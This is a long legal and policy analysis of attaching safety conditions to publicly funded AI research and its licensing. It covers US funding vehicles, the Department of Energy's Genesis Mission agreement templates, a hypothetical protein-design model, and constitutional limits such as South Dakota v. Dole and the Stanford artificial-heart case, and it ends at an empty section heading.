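# Attaching safety conditions to publicly funded AI research and its licensing

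## Public research money, AI research results and the rights in them

A safety condition is a term in a funding agreement or licence that requires or forbids something to prevent harm from research or its results. Governments have long attached terms to the research they fund, on matters such as bookkeeping, the ownership of inventions and the treatment of human subjects. Many now fund research in artificial intelligence (AI), and could include terms about its dangers in the same agreements. Whether such terms would work depends partly on the kind of funding agreement, what the project produced and who holds the rights in the results.

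### Four ways of paying for research

US federal law sorts most funding agreements by their purpose, under a chapter of the United States Code reproduced in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Using Procurement Contracts and Grant and Cooperative Agreements* (2021). An agency uses a procurement contract when it mainly wants to acquire property or services for the government's own direct use. It uses a grant when it mainly wants to give a recipient a thing of value for a public purpose authorised by statute, and does not expect to be substantially involved in the work. If it does expect to be, it uses a cooperative agreement. An agency may also choose a contract whenever it decides that one is appropriate in a specific case. According to the notes on the statute, a "thing of value" includes money, property and services, which would seem to cover time on a government supercomputer.

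A contractor owes the government a product or service, and procurement rules, chiefly the Federal Acquisition Regulation, set many of the terms. A grant recipient usually owes no product but must use the money properly and comply with the terms of the award. In *One Bad NOFO?*, Bateyko and Levy (2025) trace those terms from statutes and executive orders, through the government-wide rules of the Office of Management and Budget, to the conditions of a single programme. The programme's conditions appear in a notice of funding opportunity (NOFO), which sets out what the agency will fund and how it will judge applicants.

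The notice matters because an agency can rarely add rules once funding has begun. The Department of Housing and Urban Development ran into this problem after paying for security cameras in public housing. Some housing officials used the cameras, sometimes with facial recognition, to watch their own residents and gather grounds for eviction. When members of Congress demanded that the department intervene, it answered that the officials had broken no rule. It then banned automated surveillance in future grants. Agencies can recover money from recipients who stray from a grant's goals, a power often called clawback, but Bateyko and Levy report that agencies seldom use it. An agency is somewhat better placed under a cooperative agreement, because its staff may help with the work or oversee it as it proceeds.

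No statute or regulation defines the other transaction. Halchin's *Other Transaction (OT) Authority* (2011), a report for Congress, describes it as a special vehicle that is not a contract, grant or cooperative agreement, and that only agencies with specific authority may use. Other transactions are generally exempt from procurement law, as the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Defense Use of Other Transaction Authority* (2019) explains, so the parties can negotiate much more. Michael Wagner, a lawyer who advises government contractors, notes that the Department of Energy can use this freedom to ask for terms that a grant or an ordinary contract might not allow, such as broad government rights to use new inventions. A company in a strong bargaining position can also use it to get a term removed.

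Payment terms also differ. For its Genesis Mission, a programme that applies AI to science, the Department of Energy offers two forms of other transaction, according to Inside Government Contracts' *DOE Announces a New Funding Opportunity Under the Genesis Mission* (2026). One reimburses costs on terms similar to a grant's. The other pays a fixed price for each completed milestone. Under the Department of Energy's *Sample OT and Project Agreements for DE FOA 0003612*, funding for later milestones depends on the department's approval of the earlier ones. A funder has more leverage over a project when it can withhold the next payment than when it must recover money already paid.

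The Defense Department uses other transactions on a far larger scale. GAO (2025), the audit office of Congress, found that the department's prototype agreements alone came to over $16 billion in fiscal year 2024. A separate type of other transaction covers basic, applied and advanced research; the Defense Acquisition University's *Contracting Cone* notes that it does not authorize a follow-on production contract.

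### What an AI project produces

The most familiar product of AI research is the paper, which reports a method and its results. The team also writes code to prepare the data, train the model and run it. The data may be a product too, if the team collected or cleaned it. Training produces the model weights, the numbers that determine what the model does. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run or alter the model without repeating the expensive computation that produced them. The team may also have made an invention, such as a new training method, which it can patent. An invention conceived or first made to work under a US federal funding agreement is a "subject invention", and the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 gives the government certain rights in it.

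These products can be released separately. Vincent, Bau and colleagues (2023), in *An Alternative to Regulation*, distinguish the methods and data used in training from the design, parameters and knowledge inside the trained model, and observe that a participant in a public project may contribute some methods and hold others back. Companies already release some parts of a model and withhold others. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field by a Stanford University institute, covers 95 notable models from 2025. Developers released 80 of them without training code and only four with open-source training code. Outsiders could use 45 of the 95 through an API, which passes requests to a model on the developer's machines, but did not receive the weights.

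Funding agreements also divide research results by the type of right that covers them. The Department of Energy's *Sample Other Transaction Agrements for DE-FOA-0003612* put patent rights in one appendix and data rights in another, so a condition in the patent appendix might never apply to a model's weights.

### Owning, licensing and assigning

Under the statute quoted in the US patent office's manual, a patent owner may stop others from making, using, selling or offering to sell the invention in the United States, or importing it. The patent gives the owner no physical control over the knowledge, which it makes public. Copyright ordinarily covers code and the text of papers, and it also consists of rights against other people. Whether copyright covers model weights is unsettled. In practice, developers control weights mostly by keeping them secret and by making contracts with the people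 who receive them.

A licence grants permission while the owner keeps ownership. The patent office describes it as a transfer of less than the entire ownership interest, and its manual gives limits of time, territory and field of use as examples. A university could license a patented method for drug discovery only, for ten years, in North America. If the licence is exclusive, the owner promises to license nobody else within those limits; otherwise, the owner may license others. A licence can also impose duties on the licensee, which makes it a natural place for a safety condition.

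An assignment transfers ownership, in whole or in part. The USPTO's *Ownership/Assignability of Patents and Applications* (2024) states that patents have the attributes of personal property and that the owner can assign them by a written instrument. The patent office keeps a register of such interests and records documents on request, but nobody keeps a comparable register for model weights. If a buyer acquires all the shares in a firm, the firm still owns its patents and is still the party to its licences, so no assignment need take place even though control of the firm has changed. A licensor who wants a say in such a sale has to write that into the licence.

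### How much AI research public money pays for

US federal agencies put about $3.9 billion into AI research and development in fiscal year 2024 and an estimated $4.2 billion in 2025, according to the National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026). The president requested $2.8 billion for 2026, a third less than the 2025 estimate, though the council notes that actual spending in high-priority fields tends to exceed the request. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* (2026) puts all federal research and development at an estimated $192.2 billion in 2025, so AI's share was a little over 2 per cent.

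Even the $4.2 billion overstates spending on AI research itself. About $1.8 billion of it is the AI-related part of programmes with another main subject, such as large-scale data management or computing infrastructure. The National Institutes of Health account for nearly $1.3 billion of the total, more than three-quarters of it in programmes of this kind. The National Science Foundation comes next with about $0.9 billion.

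Stanford HAI counts differently, from records of individual awards, and so can show which agreements carried the money between 2013 and 2024:

| Type of agreement | AI-related awards | Total | Median award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | 22,364 | $15.9 billion | $304,000 |
| Procurement contract | 3,347 | $3.9 billion | $150,000 |
| Other transaction | 185 | $0.65 billion | just under $1 million |

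Stanford HAI's total for 2024 is nearly $5.9 billion, well above the official figure, probably in part because the award records include purchases of AI products and services as well as research. Grants dominate either way, so a safety condition for publicly funded AI research in the United States would mostly have to be a grant term, even though other transactions leave more room to negotiate one. For Europe, Stanford HAI has data only on contracts, worth about $3.7 billion over the same years, because grant data is not systematically available there. That figure may miss most of the research money.

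Private investment in AI is far larger than public funding. Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* compares the US public total for those twelve years, about $20.4 billion, with $285.9 billion of private investment in 2025 alone. The comparison is rough, since investors' money also pays for buildings, machines and sales staff. Companies also produced most of the notable models of 2025, 87 of 95 on their own and another five with universities. Universities on their own produced one. The developers of the most resource-intensive systems include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all privately financed.

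The pattern for papers is nearly the reverse. Among AI publications of 2024 with a known affiliation, 68 per cent came from academia and 11.5 per cent from industry. A university affiliation does not prove government funding, but universities receive much of the grant money. The National Science and Technology Council describes federal AI research as work that "intentionally complements industry investments", and lists basic methods, datasets, test environments and evaluation among its subjects. Funding terms can therefore cover much of the published science and many specialised scientific models. They do not apply to a company that trains a leading model with its investors' money, unless that company also takes a public award or needs a licence to something produced with public money.

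### An invented case

Suppose a US university wins a $3 million federal grant, about ten times the median AI grant, and time on a public supercomputer. Its researchers train a protein-design model. A user describes a property, such as binding to a certain virus, and the model proposes amino acid sequences that might have it. The model would be useful to drug developers, but it might also be useful to someone who wanted to make a new toxin.

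The team publishes a paper and makes its code publicly available for download. The university patents the training method. It licenses the weights to a start-up instead of posting them, and the start-up builds a drug-discovery service on them. Two years later a foreign firm buys the start-up. The university still owns its patent and still has a contract with the same company, but that company's owners are now abroad, and the computers that hold the weights may be too.

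The original grant could also include a safety condition. Before anyone outside the project receives the weights, the university would have to test whether the model gives real help in designing toxins. It would also have to require every recipient of the weights to run the same test on any altered version before passing it on. This second requirement is a flow-down clause, a term that a recipient must repeat in its own agreements with others.

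### The argument in five premises

The case for conditions of this kind rests on five premises:

1. The state may impose the condition.
2. The condition reaches the result that could do harm.
3. The condition says something that an outsider can check.
4. Someone enforces the condition, even after the result has changed hands.
5. The gain in safety exceeds the loss to research.

If all five premises hold, the state has good reason to attach the condition. The argument is weaker than it may look, because they must all hold for the same condition and the same research result. In the hypothetical case, a term that applies to subject inventions covers the patented training method, but the danger lies mainly in the weights. A vague duty to use the model responsibly might survive every legal challenge but give an auditor nothing to test.

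The start-up's sale to the foreign firm could weaken the condition's duty to test altered versions, which is useful only to the extent that someone can enforce it against the new owners. If the university tested the original model before signing the licence, the sale does not reduce the benefit of that test.

The last premise requires comparing the condition's losses with its gains, and both are hard to measure. The losses include results that researchers publish late or never, and projects that able applicants decide not to propose. The gains depend on what would have happened without the condition. If a private company could soon build an equally capable protein-design model without public money, the condition prevents less harm than if the university's model were the only one of its kind.

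## What a safety condition says, and how often AI funding carries one

A funding agreement can be dozens of pages long and contain no safety conditions. Most of its terms protect public money, settle who owns the results or keep the economic benefits in the funding country. Some of these terms look like safety conditions, particularly when they restrict who may receive a technology.

### Telling safety conditions from other terms

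A safety condition is a term whose purpose is to prevent harm. Drafters do not always state a term's purpose, but readers can usually infer it by asking whether the term applies more strictly when the result is more dangerous, and whether a breach would put anyone at risk or the state would only lose money, rights or a commercial lead.

A duty to keep receipts, to tell the funding agency about new inventions, or to manufacture products in the United States fails on both counts. A ban on giving a model to firms in a rival country is harder to classify. If the model could help someone design a weapon, the ban may well prevent harm. But if the ban covers every result of the project, dangerous or not, and leaves the recipient free to sell the most dangerous model to anyone at home, its main purpose is probably national advantage, even if it sometimes makes people safer.

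### Five kinds of demand

Safety conditions for AI research usually require one of five things: a property of the model, a test before release, a limit on release, a limit on use, or a report when something goes wrong. The evidence of a breach differs for each type.

A design condition might require the protein-design model in the invented case to refuse requests for known toxins. To show a breach, someone has to run the model and compare the results with an agreed standard, such as refusing at least 99 of the 100 requests on a list. Without the list and the number, the agency and the university could test the same model and disagree about whether it complies.

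It is easier to check whether somebody ran a test. If the university must test the model before any outsider receives the weights, an auditor only needs to compare the dates of the test report and the first transfer. However, a careless test can leave the same records as a thorough one. The condition also has to state what happens after a bad result. Otherwise the university could test the model, find that it helps with toxin design and release it anyway without breaching the condition.

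The evidence that someone has breached a limit on release is a copy held by someone who isn't allowed to have it, or a licence or access log that shows how they got it. Anyone can find a copy on a public website, but a copy that a licensee quietly passes to a sister company may never be found.

The user holds most of the evidence that it has broken a ban on certain uses. If the start-up runs the protein model on its own machines, the university can't see the requests or the proteins. To detect a breach, it would need a right to inspect the start-up's records or a tip from an employee. Without either, it might learn of the breach only from the harm it caused.

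Incident reporting has a similar weakness. An agency that receives no reports cannot tell whether there were no incidents or the recipient didn't report them. To prove a breach, the agency must learn from another source that an incident occurred and that the recipient knew about it. A precise definition and a fixed deadline would at least prevent arguments about whether the recipient had to report an incident.

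### How often funding notices set conditions on AI

Bateyko and Levy provide a count for US federal grants. They collected funding notices from Grants.gov, the government's central grants site, in three rounds between September 2023 and January 2025. The site held 80,246 records. They kept only notices for discretionary awards, in which the agency chooses the recipients, and excluded defence and intelligence agencies. This left 40,514 complete notices from 2009 to 2024.

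They then searched the notices for 13 terms, such as "machine learning" and "foundation model", taken from White House guidance on federal use of AI. They reviewed the 633 matches by hand and discarded any in which the term was incidental, such as those where it appeared only in a standard appendix. Of the 407 that remained, 124 funded research on AI, 108 funded education and training, 60 funded the creation or use of AI tools, and six encouraged work with industry. The other 109 only suggested AI as a way to reach another goal.

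Only nine of the 407, about 2 per cent, set criteria or conditions specific to AI. Few of these would meet the definition of a safety condition used here. The Library of Congress barred recipients from using generative AI to produce teaching materials. The Environmental Protection Agency refused to fund "black box concepts" such as machine learning in a programme on water pollution, because it wanted predictions that people could explain. One State Department programme excluded AI projects partly because it had nobody qualified to evaluate them.

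Two other funding notices came closer to setting a safety condition. In 2018 the National Institute of Justice funded AI tools to combat human trafficking and required recipients to deliver their prototypes for outside auditing. In 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services asked applicants to show that they knew the government's principles for safe and responsible AI, a requirement they could meet before doing any of the work.

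Safety conditions were scarce even though some of the projects could cause harm. Bateyko and Levy identified 25 notices in areas such as policing, education and healthcare, where White House guidance might require an impact assessment and advance testing if an agency bought the same AI for its own use. The 2024 version expressly exempted grants, although advocacy groups had asked for them to be included, and the 2025 version does not apply to them either. Agencies could have adopted similar rules voluntarily, but Bateyko and Levy found only two mentions of grants or financial assistance, both cursory, in 22 agencies' plans for complying with the 2024 guidance.

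The count has gaps that matter especially for research. It omits the National Science Foundation and the National Institutes of Health, both major research funders, probably because they run their own sites for funding notices. Other agencies often posted only a link to the full text. The search terms exclude older labels such as "big data". Bateyko and Levy counted a condition only if the agency tied it to AI, so the count leaves out general rules on data management, even those that restrained an AI project. Because some notices mix firm requirements with advice, another reader might get a slightly different number.

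The study therefore supports only the claim that conditions on AI were rare, and safety conditions rarer, in the notices that non-defence agencies other than the two big research funders posted in full up to 2024. Practice may have begun to change soon afterwards. In January 2025 the National Institute of Justice required applicants for one programme to identify the risks their use of AI posed to safety and rights.

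### The Genesis Mission agreements

The Genesis Mission agreements contain many more safety terms than any of those notices. In 2026 the Department of Energy offered $293 million to teams applying AI to more than 20 challenges, including biotechnology, nuclear energy and automated laboratories. Small projects receive $500,000 to $750,000 over nine months, and large ones $6 million to $15 million over three years. According to Wagner, the department selected 278 projects for potential awards.

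The templates the Department of Energy posted on 2 July 2026 have two layers. The upper layer is the main agreement between the department and the recipient, with appendices on milestones, patents, data and reporting. The lower layer is a project agreement among the team members. For this layer, the department supplies a short Bridge Agreement between a participant and a national laboratory, and a Data Use Agreement. The Data Use Agreement is a long table of terms about data and models, and it contains most of the terms written with AI safety in mind.

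Both layers use the term "AI artifact", which covers any dataset, code, model, prompt, output, documentation or test suite that the team creates, uses or improves under the project agreement. The term expressly includes model weights, so a condition on AI artifacts would apply to weights whether or not a patent or copyright covers them. It also includes models that existed before the project if the team uses them. The Data Use Agreement separates these "background" artifacts from the ones that the project develops.

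In the main agreement, however, the term appears only in clauses about rights. For example, the recipient must warrant that its artifacts do not infringe anyone's intellectual property, and the team must agree on who holds which rights in them.

### Safety terms in the main agreement

The main agreement's one AI-specific safety term is in the milestone for creating a model. It requires the model to "demonstrate capabilities for interpretability, control, and robustness against adversarial attacks". The template doesn't define these three terms. Usually, interpretability means people can work out why a model gives the answers it does, control means they can direct or stop it, and robustness means it withstands inputs designed to make it fail. The same passage also calls for secure design to reduce the risk of misuse or unauthorised access.

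The whole passage is optional because it is in square brackets, which the template uses for text that negotiators fill in, change or delete. In the cost-reimbursement version of the agreement, a note also lets the parties remove the entire objective if the project will not produce a model.

The next item in the milestone requires the recipient to provide the model to the scientific community through the American Science Cloud, the department's shared platform for computing, data and models. The item's main duty is not in brackets, so a recipient could be required to distribute a model but not, under the same milestone, to make it robust.

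If negotiators keep the bracketed passage, its value depends on what they add to it. Under the milestone version, the department pays only after verifying that the recipient has met the criteria, so a numerical pass mark for robustness would give the department leverage, but the template doesn't include one. The template also requires the department to describe specifically what is wrong with any work it rejects, and bars it from withholding acceptance unreasonably, so an official who merely felt that a model was not interpretable enough would have a weak case for refusing payment.

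The firm safety terms in the main agreement are general ones that would suit a chemistry project just as well:

- The recipient must report certain incidents as soon as possible. They include deaths, injuries requiring hospital treatment, failures of hazard controls, damage of more than $50,000 to government equipment, and anything likely to attract media attention. The list does not mention stolen weights or misuse of a model, which the recipient would have to report only if they fell under one of the general headings.
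- A recipient that believes its results need classification must send them to the department and restrict access to them for up to 30 days, or up to 90 days for information about nuclear energy or nuclear materials. If the department does not answer in time, the duty to restrict access lapses.
- Anyone working at a national laboratory must follow its safety and security rules, and the laboratory may stop the work of a team that does not.

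### Safety terms in the Data Use Agreement

The Data Use Agreement has three options for who owns a fine-tuned model (an existing model that the team has trained further) and two for who may deploy the project's models, but only one version of each safety term. It includes all the safety terms by default, though the parties can negotiate changes before signing. How firmly each term binds the parties depends on its wording.

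Under the template, the parties "will" implement a responsible AI plan that identifies, measures, reduces and documents risks. The plan must follow the AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The parties are bound to have a plan, but they largely decide what goes in it. An attachment could make the plan checkable by setting out evaluation metrics, a plan for adversarial testing and rules for deciding on release, but the template lists it among those to use "if/as needed".

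The strongest term covers models and datasets that could enable harmful capabilities, such as pathogen design, chemical weapons and attacks on critical infrastructure. Before releasing them or allowing outside use, the parties must carry out a safety assessment and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to get harmful results from the system. The hypothetical protein-design model would probably qualify, so the university would have to test it before licensing the weights to the start-up.

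This term still leaves much to the parties' judgment. They decide whether a model "could enable" harm, and if they decide it could not, there will be no test report to check that decision against. The safety assessment must follow the NIST standard "applicable for the project", but the template does not specify which standard that is or what result would prevent release.

A separate term on controlled distribution addresses that last gap, but it does not require the parties to withhold anything. It applies to "high-risk" artifacts, and the agreement defines high-risk AI as systems whose misuse or failure could materially affect safety, security, critical infrastructure, biosafety or national security. The parties "may" restrict access to such artifacts or decline to publish them, but if they release them, they "must" attach usage restrictions and technical safeguards that match the risk.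 That duty could conflict with the agreement's suggested open-source licences, which include MIT and Apache-2.0, because those two allow use for any purpose.

The pre-publication review term requires the parties to coordinate publications, releases and demonstrations to protect confidential data, private data and export-controlled information. It does not mention dangerous capabilities. Under the Bridge Agreement, the other party has 30 days to object in writing, but the publishing party only has to consider the objection. A laboratory that thought a paper too dangerous to publish could delay it by a month, but would then need some other ground, such as export control law, to stop it.

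The term on prohibited uses adds little to existing law. It requires users of project artifacts to comply with applicable laws, regulations and national security requirements, but lists no forbidden purposes. The incident term requires each party to "promptly" tell the other about security incidents affecting AI artifacts. It sets no deadline in days and does not require either party to tell the department.

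The parties must also keep training and evaluation logs, records of where their data came from, and the settings of each version of the model, in enough detail to reproduce the results and "support safety audits". The Data Use Agreement does not appoint an auditor or set a retention period for the logs. But the main agreement requires the recipient to keep records of the research for three years after the final report, and gives the department, its inspector general and the head of the GAO access to them. A government auditor could therefore probably read the logs, even though the duty to create them comes from a contract between other parties.

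### The US-first term

The longest entry in the Data Use Agreement concerns foreign access. The recipient may not give non-public data, or rights in the project's inventions and copyrights, to entities controlled by a "country of concern" without the department's written approval. These countries include China, Russia, North Korea, Iran and Belarus. For two years after the funding agreement ends, a similar restriction applies to any foreign-owned or foreign-controlled entity. The same restrictions appear in the main agreement's data appendix for proprietary projects, but not in its appendix for open ones.

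This two-year bar is mainly about national advantage. It applies to harmless datasets as well as dangerous models, and it exempts free licences to the general public, so a recipient that may not license a model to a Canadian company could publish it for the whole world. The bar on countries of concern has a stronger safety rationale, because it might keep an unpublished model from a hostile government. But it also applies regardless of how dangerous the result is, and it does not restrict dangerous users in the United States.

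The foreign-access term is much stronger than the safety terms. It voids any forbidden transfer, makes a violation a breach, and includes a flow-down clause that extends it to all subawards and contracts that may involve non-public data. The terms on red-team testing and controlled distribution have none of these provisions. In the invented case, the university would have to test its own model, but no flow-down clause would require the start-up to test an altered version.

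### Which projects get the safety terms

A project that intends to publish everything can use a different Bridge Agreement, which has no Data Use Agreement. The parties agree to release the project's data, code and model weights under an open-source licence. As in the standard version, each has 30 days to comment on the other's publications, but the agreement does not require testing for harmful capabilities first.

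Fermilab's *Clause H.46* (2026) makes this division a rule for projects that a national laboratory leads. The clause is part of the contract under which a private operator runs Fermilab, a physics laboratory, for the government. Projects that include open research must use the open Bridge Agreement, and other projects must use the standard one together with a Data Use Agreement.

The safety test is thus a default only for projects where someone will keep control of the weights. Projects that will let anyone copy the weights need it more, because nobody can recall weights after publication. The department may intend to keep hazardous projects off the open route, and negotiators could add a test to an open project's milestones, but the templates require neither.

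The type of institution leading the project may also matter. Of the 278 selected projects, universities lead 168, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and other non-profit organisations four. Wagner reports that every for-profit recipient must negotiate an other transaction agreement, including a company that joins a university's project as a subrecipient, but does not report the same requirement for universities.

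The templates suggest that universities may sign them too. Both patent appendices contain special terms for non-profit organisations, which include universities. But the department adapted these appendices from a standard federal patent clause and may simply have kept its non-profit terms. It is therefore unclear whether the university-led projects, about 60 per cent of the total, have the same terms. A university without a national laboratory as a partner would also have less reason to sign the Data Use Agreement, because the department wrote it for a laboratory and a participant.

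### What an outsider could check

An outsider might be a government auditor with access to records or a member of the public without it. The table shows what outsiders could examine under each main term.

| Term | Force | Evidence of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability, control and robustness | Optional; main agreement | None that is conclusive, unless negotiators add a test and a pass mark |
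| Responsible AI plan | Binding once the parties sign the Data Use Agreement | No plan, or a plan that omits a required element |
| Red-team test and safety assessment | Binding if release could enable harm | Release before the date of the test report, or no report |
| Controlled distribution | Withholding is optional; safeguards on release are binding | A high-risk model on public offer without usage restrictions |
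| Model card | Binding for each released model | A released model without a card |
| Security incident report | Binding; report goes to the other party | An incident that one party knew of and did not report |
| Logs | Binding | Missing records, or results that nobody can reproduce from them |
| US-first deployment | Binding for two years | A licence or transfer to a foreign-controlled entity without approval |

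The public could check very few of these terms. The easiest to check is the model card, a document that describes a model's intended use, limitations, known risks and recommended safeguards. Anyone who can download the model can see whether it has one. The public could also see whether a published model came with usage restrictions, but not whether the parties had privately classed it as high-risk.

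An auditor could also compare test dates with release dates. Neither could easily show that a test was too weak, since the template lets the parties choose the tests.

### What happens on a breach

If a recipient breaks the main agreement, the Department of Energy sends a notice that explains the breach and allows at least 30 days to correct it. For a material breach, the recipient has ten days to respond with a plan to correct it. If that fails, the department may end the agreement and withhold any unpaid money. The agreement expressly allows the department to take back payments only for serious risks of foreign influence that the parties cannot reduce. For other breaches, the agreement refers to a list of remedies in federal regulations.

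The recipient can dispute a finding of breach. The two sides first try to settle the matter informally, after which the department's agreements officer issues a written decision. The recipient has 90 days to appeal to the department's senior procurement executive, whose ruling is the department's final decision. The recipient cannot appeal a decision about foreign influence.

A recipient that skips the red-team test breaks the Data Use Agreement, a contract with the laboratory. The main agreement requires the team to sign a project agreement and show the department a copy, but no article expressly makes a later breach of that contract a breach of the main agreement. Under the Bridge Agreement, the laboratory and the participant try to resolve disputes themselves, if necessary through a mediator they both accept. Either can leave on 30 days' notice.

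The laboratory may hesitate to insist on the testing requirement with a partner whose cooperation it needs. But the parties cannot quietly drop the requirement after signing, because the department must approve any material change to the Data Use Agreement.

Whatever the laboratory does, the participant has a financial reason to be careful, because it must compensate the government and the laboratory, as far as state law permits, for claims over injury or property damage from products that it or its licensees derive from the work. This could be a strong incentive for a large company, but it would matter less to a start-up with few assets, or where nobody could trace the harm to a particular model.

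The ordinary remedies are also weakest after release. A recipient that has received its last payment loses little if the department ends the agreement, and ending it does not retrieve published weights. The department could use its leverage earlier by making the red-team report a deliverable under the model milestone. The recipient would then have to submit the report before being paid for that milestone, and the department would see the results itself.

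## The legal power to impose conditions on research money

A government can attach terms to research money because nobody has to take it. A university that signs a grant agreement consents to duties that the state might be unable to impose on everyone, such as testing a model before sharing it with outsiders. Even with consent, a condition in the United States must fall within constitutional limits on federal spending and the powers Congress gave the agency, and it must respect the recipient's First Amendment right to free speech.

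### Limits on conditional spending

The Supreme Court set out the main limits in South Dakota v. Dole (1987). Congress had told the Secretary of Transportation to withhold 5 per cent of certain highway funds from any state that let people under 21 buy alcohol. South Dakota, where 19-year-olds could buy weak beer, objected that Congress had no power to set a drinking age. The Court upheld the condition without deciding whether Congress could have set the age directly. It held that the spending must serve the general welfare, and that a condition must be unambiguous, relate to the federal interest in the programme, and not require anything the Constitution forbids. It also warned that financial pressure could at some point become compulsion.

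A toxin test for a federally funded protein-design model would meet these limits more easily than the drinking-age condition did, since the project itself creates the risk. Courts are also unlikely to find the test coercive. The Supreme Court first struck down a federal spending condition as coercive in National Federation of Independent Business v. Sebelius (2012). States that refused to expand Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, stood to lose all their existing Medicaid money, which was more than a tenth of a typical state's budget. Losing one $3 million grant is not comparable. A threat to cut off all of a university's federal research money over a term in one grant would be harder to defend.

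The requirement of clear notice comes from Pennhurst State School and Hospital v. Halderman (1981). Residents of a Pennsylvania institution for people with intellectual disabilities argued that a federal funding statute gave them an enforceable right to treatment in the least restrictive setting. The Court compared such statutes to contracts, whose terms a state must accept knowingly. Congress must therefore state its conditions unambiguously, and the Court found that it had not done so in this statute. The Court has since applied the comparison to private recipients too, as in Cummings v. Premier Rehab Keller (2022), where it used the comparison to limit the damages that a physiotherapy business could owe.

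A duty to use a model responsibly may not be unlawful just because it is vague, but a court that followed this reasoning would hesitate to punish a university for misunderstanding it. A condition that named a test and a pass mark would avoid this problem.

### Authority from Congress

An agency has only the powers that Congress gives it. The Congressional Research Service's *May 2026 Proposed Rule on Uniform Guidance for Federal Grants* (2026) ranks the rules that govern a grant, with the programme's authorising statute at the top, federal regulations below it, and agency guidance and the terms of the individual agreement at the bottom. A safety condition in a grant agreement must therefore be consistent with the statute and regulations.

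Congress need not have mentioned AI, or safety, for an agency to have the necessary authority. When Stanford University challenged a term in a medical research contract in 1991, it argued that no statute authorised the term. The court disagreed, because the health department's broad power to make research contracts was enough. (Stanford won on other grounds.)

Courts sometimes find that an agency had no authority to impose a condition. In 2017 the Justice Department told cities they had to cooperate with immigration officers to receive certain policing grants. Several appeals courts held that Congress had not given the department the power to add that condition, although one upheld it. Congress had set a formula for distributing those grants, which left the department little discretion. Research agencies usually choose their projects and negotiate the work, so they have a better claim to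 decide how a project should manage its risks.

That claim weakens as the condition extends beyond the project. An agency that required its grantees to test every model they owned would be close to regulating AI development in general. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a legal analysis that favours restrictions on dangerous AI, argues that such regulation would need new legislation. It relies partly on the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides matters of great economic and political importance.

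### Why timing matters

Before an award, the agency writes the terms and an applicant can accept or decline them. Afterwards, the agency generally needs the recipient's consent to change the agreement. The Court in Pennhurst also objected to surprising recipients with conditions after they had accepted the money. This is why the housing department could ban automated surveillance only in future grants.

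An agency can work around this difficulty by putting a new term in the next award or renewal. It can also set stricter terms at the outset for recipients it considers high-risk. According to Bateyko and Levy, doing so depends on a review of the applicant's past compliance and ability to meet the grant's goals.

Neither option helps much if, halfway through a three-year project, a model turns out to be more dangerous than anyone expected. The agency could prepare for this by writing a trigger into the original agreement. The protein-design grant might require the university to store the weights on a secure server, and to ask the agency before sharing them, if the model exceeds a stated score on a toxin test. The university would know about the duty when it signed, though nobody would know yet whether it would apply.

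### Unconstitutional conditions

Under the doctrine of unconstitutional conditions, the government may not use a benefit to make someone give up a constitutional right, even if it had no obligation to offer the benefit. Without this rule, an agency could offer grants only to scientists who promised never to criticise it. But every funding programme favours some speech over other speech, and an agency can pay for a study of malaria without violating the rights of people who would rather write about cancer.

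In Rust v. Sullivan (1991), the Supreme Court upheld a rule that barred staff in federally funded family planning projects from discussing abortion with patients. The Court treated the rule as a limit on the project rather than on the clinic, because a clinic could still provide abortions and campaign for them through separate programmes that did not use the federal money.

The Court reached the opposite result in Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International (2013). A statute on AIDS funding required recipient organisations to adopt a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. The Court held that the government may set conditions that define what it is paying for, but may not use them to control speech outside the programme. The required policy affected everything an organisation said, because an organisation cannot hold one belief while spending federal money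 and another the rest of the time. The Court conceded that the line between the two kinds of condition is not always clear, partly because the government could describe its programme broadly enough to cover almost anything.

When the same dispute returned in 2020, the Court held that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights, so Congress could require the Alliance's foreign affiliates to adopt the policy as a condition of funding. A foreign licensee working abroad would presumably have no better claim against a safety condition.

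### The Stanford artificial heart contract

The closest precedent for restricting research results is *Board of Tr. of Leland Stanford Un. v. Sullivan* (1991), decided by Judge Harold Greene of the US District Court for the District of Columbia. In 1989 one of the National Institutes of Health announced five-year contracts for research on an artificial heart, worth about $1.5 million to each of two institutions. The contract required researchers to give 45 days' notice before publishing preliminary findings. If the government's contracting officer objected, the researchers could file a written claim, which the officer had another 60 days to decide, and after that they could only sue.

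Stanford refused the clause. The institute withdrew the contract and gave it to St. Louis University, which apparently did not object. Greene ruled that the clause was a prior restraint, meaning a power to suppress speech before publication, and ordered the government to award the contract to Stanford without it. The government had conceded that it could not restrict privately funded scientists in this way, so the main question was whether paying for the research allowed it to do so.

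Greene gave two reasons why Rust did not save the clause. First, clinic staff could talk about abortion outside the funded project, but the Stanford researchers could not discuss their findings at any time or under anyone's sponsorship. Second, the lead researcher had worked on artificial hearts for almost twenty years. Even if the clause covered only what the project had discovered, Greene thought that nobody could separate those discoveries from what the researcher already knew without an intolerable inquiry into his thoughts.

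The other reason was that the Court in Rust had called universities a traditional sphere of free expression, where vague or overbroad funding conditions are invalid. The Stanford clause applied to early, unvalidated findings that could lead people to erroneous conclusions and so endanger public health or safety. Greene asked who would decide that a conclusion was erroneous, and how likely or serious the threat had to be. The contracting officer was apparently not a scientist. Because the clause left these questions open, a cautious researcher would publish nothing without approval.

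Greene's second reason is the stronger one. The first treats a project's own findings as speech outside the project, and after the 2013 decision another court might instead see a limit on those findings as part of what the government bought. Other courts need not follow Greene's decision, because he was a single trial judge, and its facts were favourable to Stanford. The health department mainly feared that early results would give patients false hope, and only twenty of the devices would be available, under strict controls. A court might give more weight to a warning that a paper contained a working method for making a toxin.

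Publication clauses continued after the ruling. COGR, an association of research universities, examined 138 awards with restrictive terms and counted 105 proposed restrictions on publication, 47 of which used the same standard Defense Department clause. Many disputes never reach court because the university negotiates the term away or declines the award. Stanford University's *Openness in Research* policy, for example, generally forbids the university to accept a grant that limits its freedom to disclose the results.

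### Code and model weights as speech

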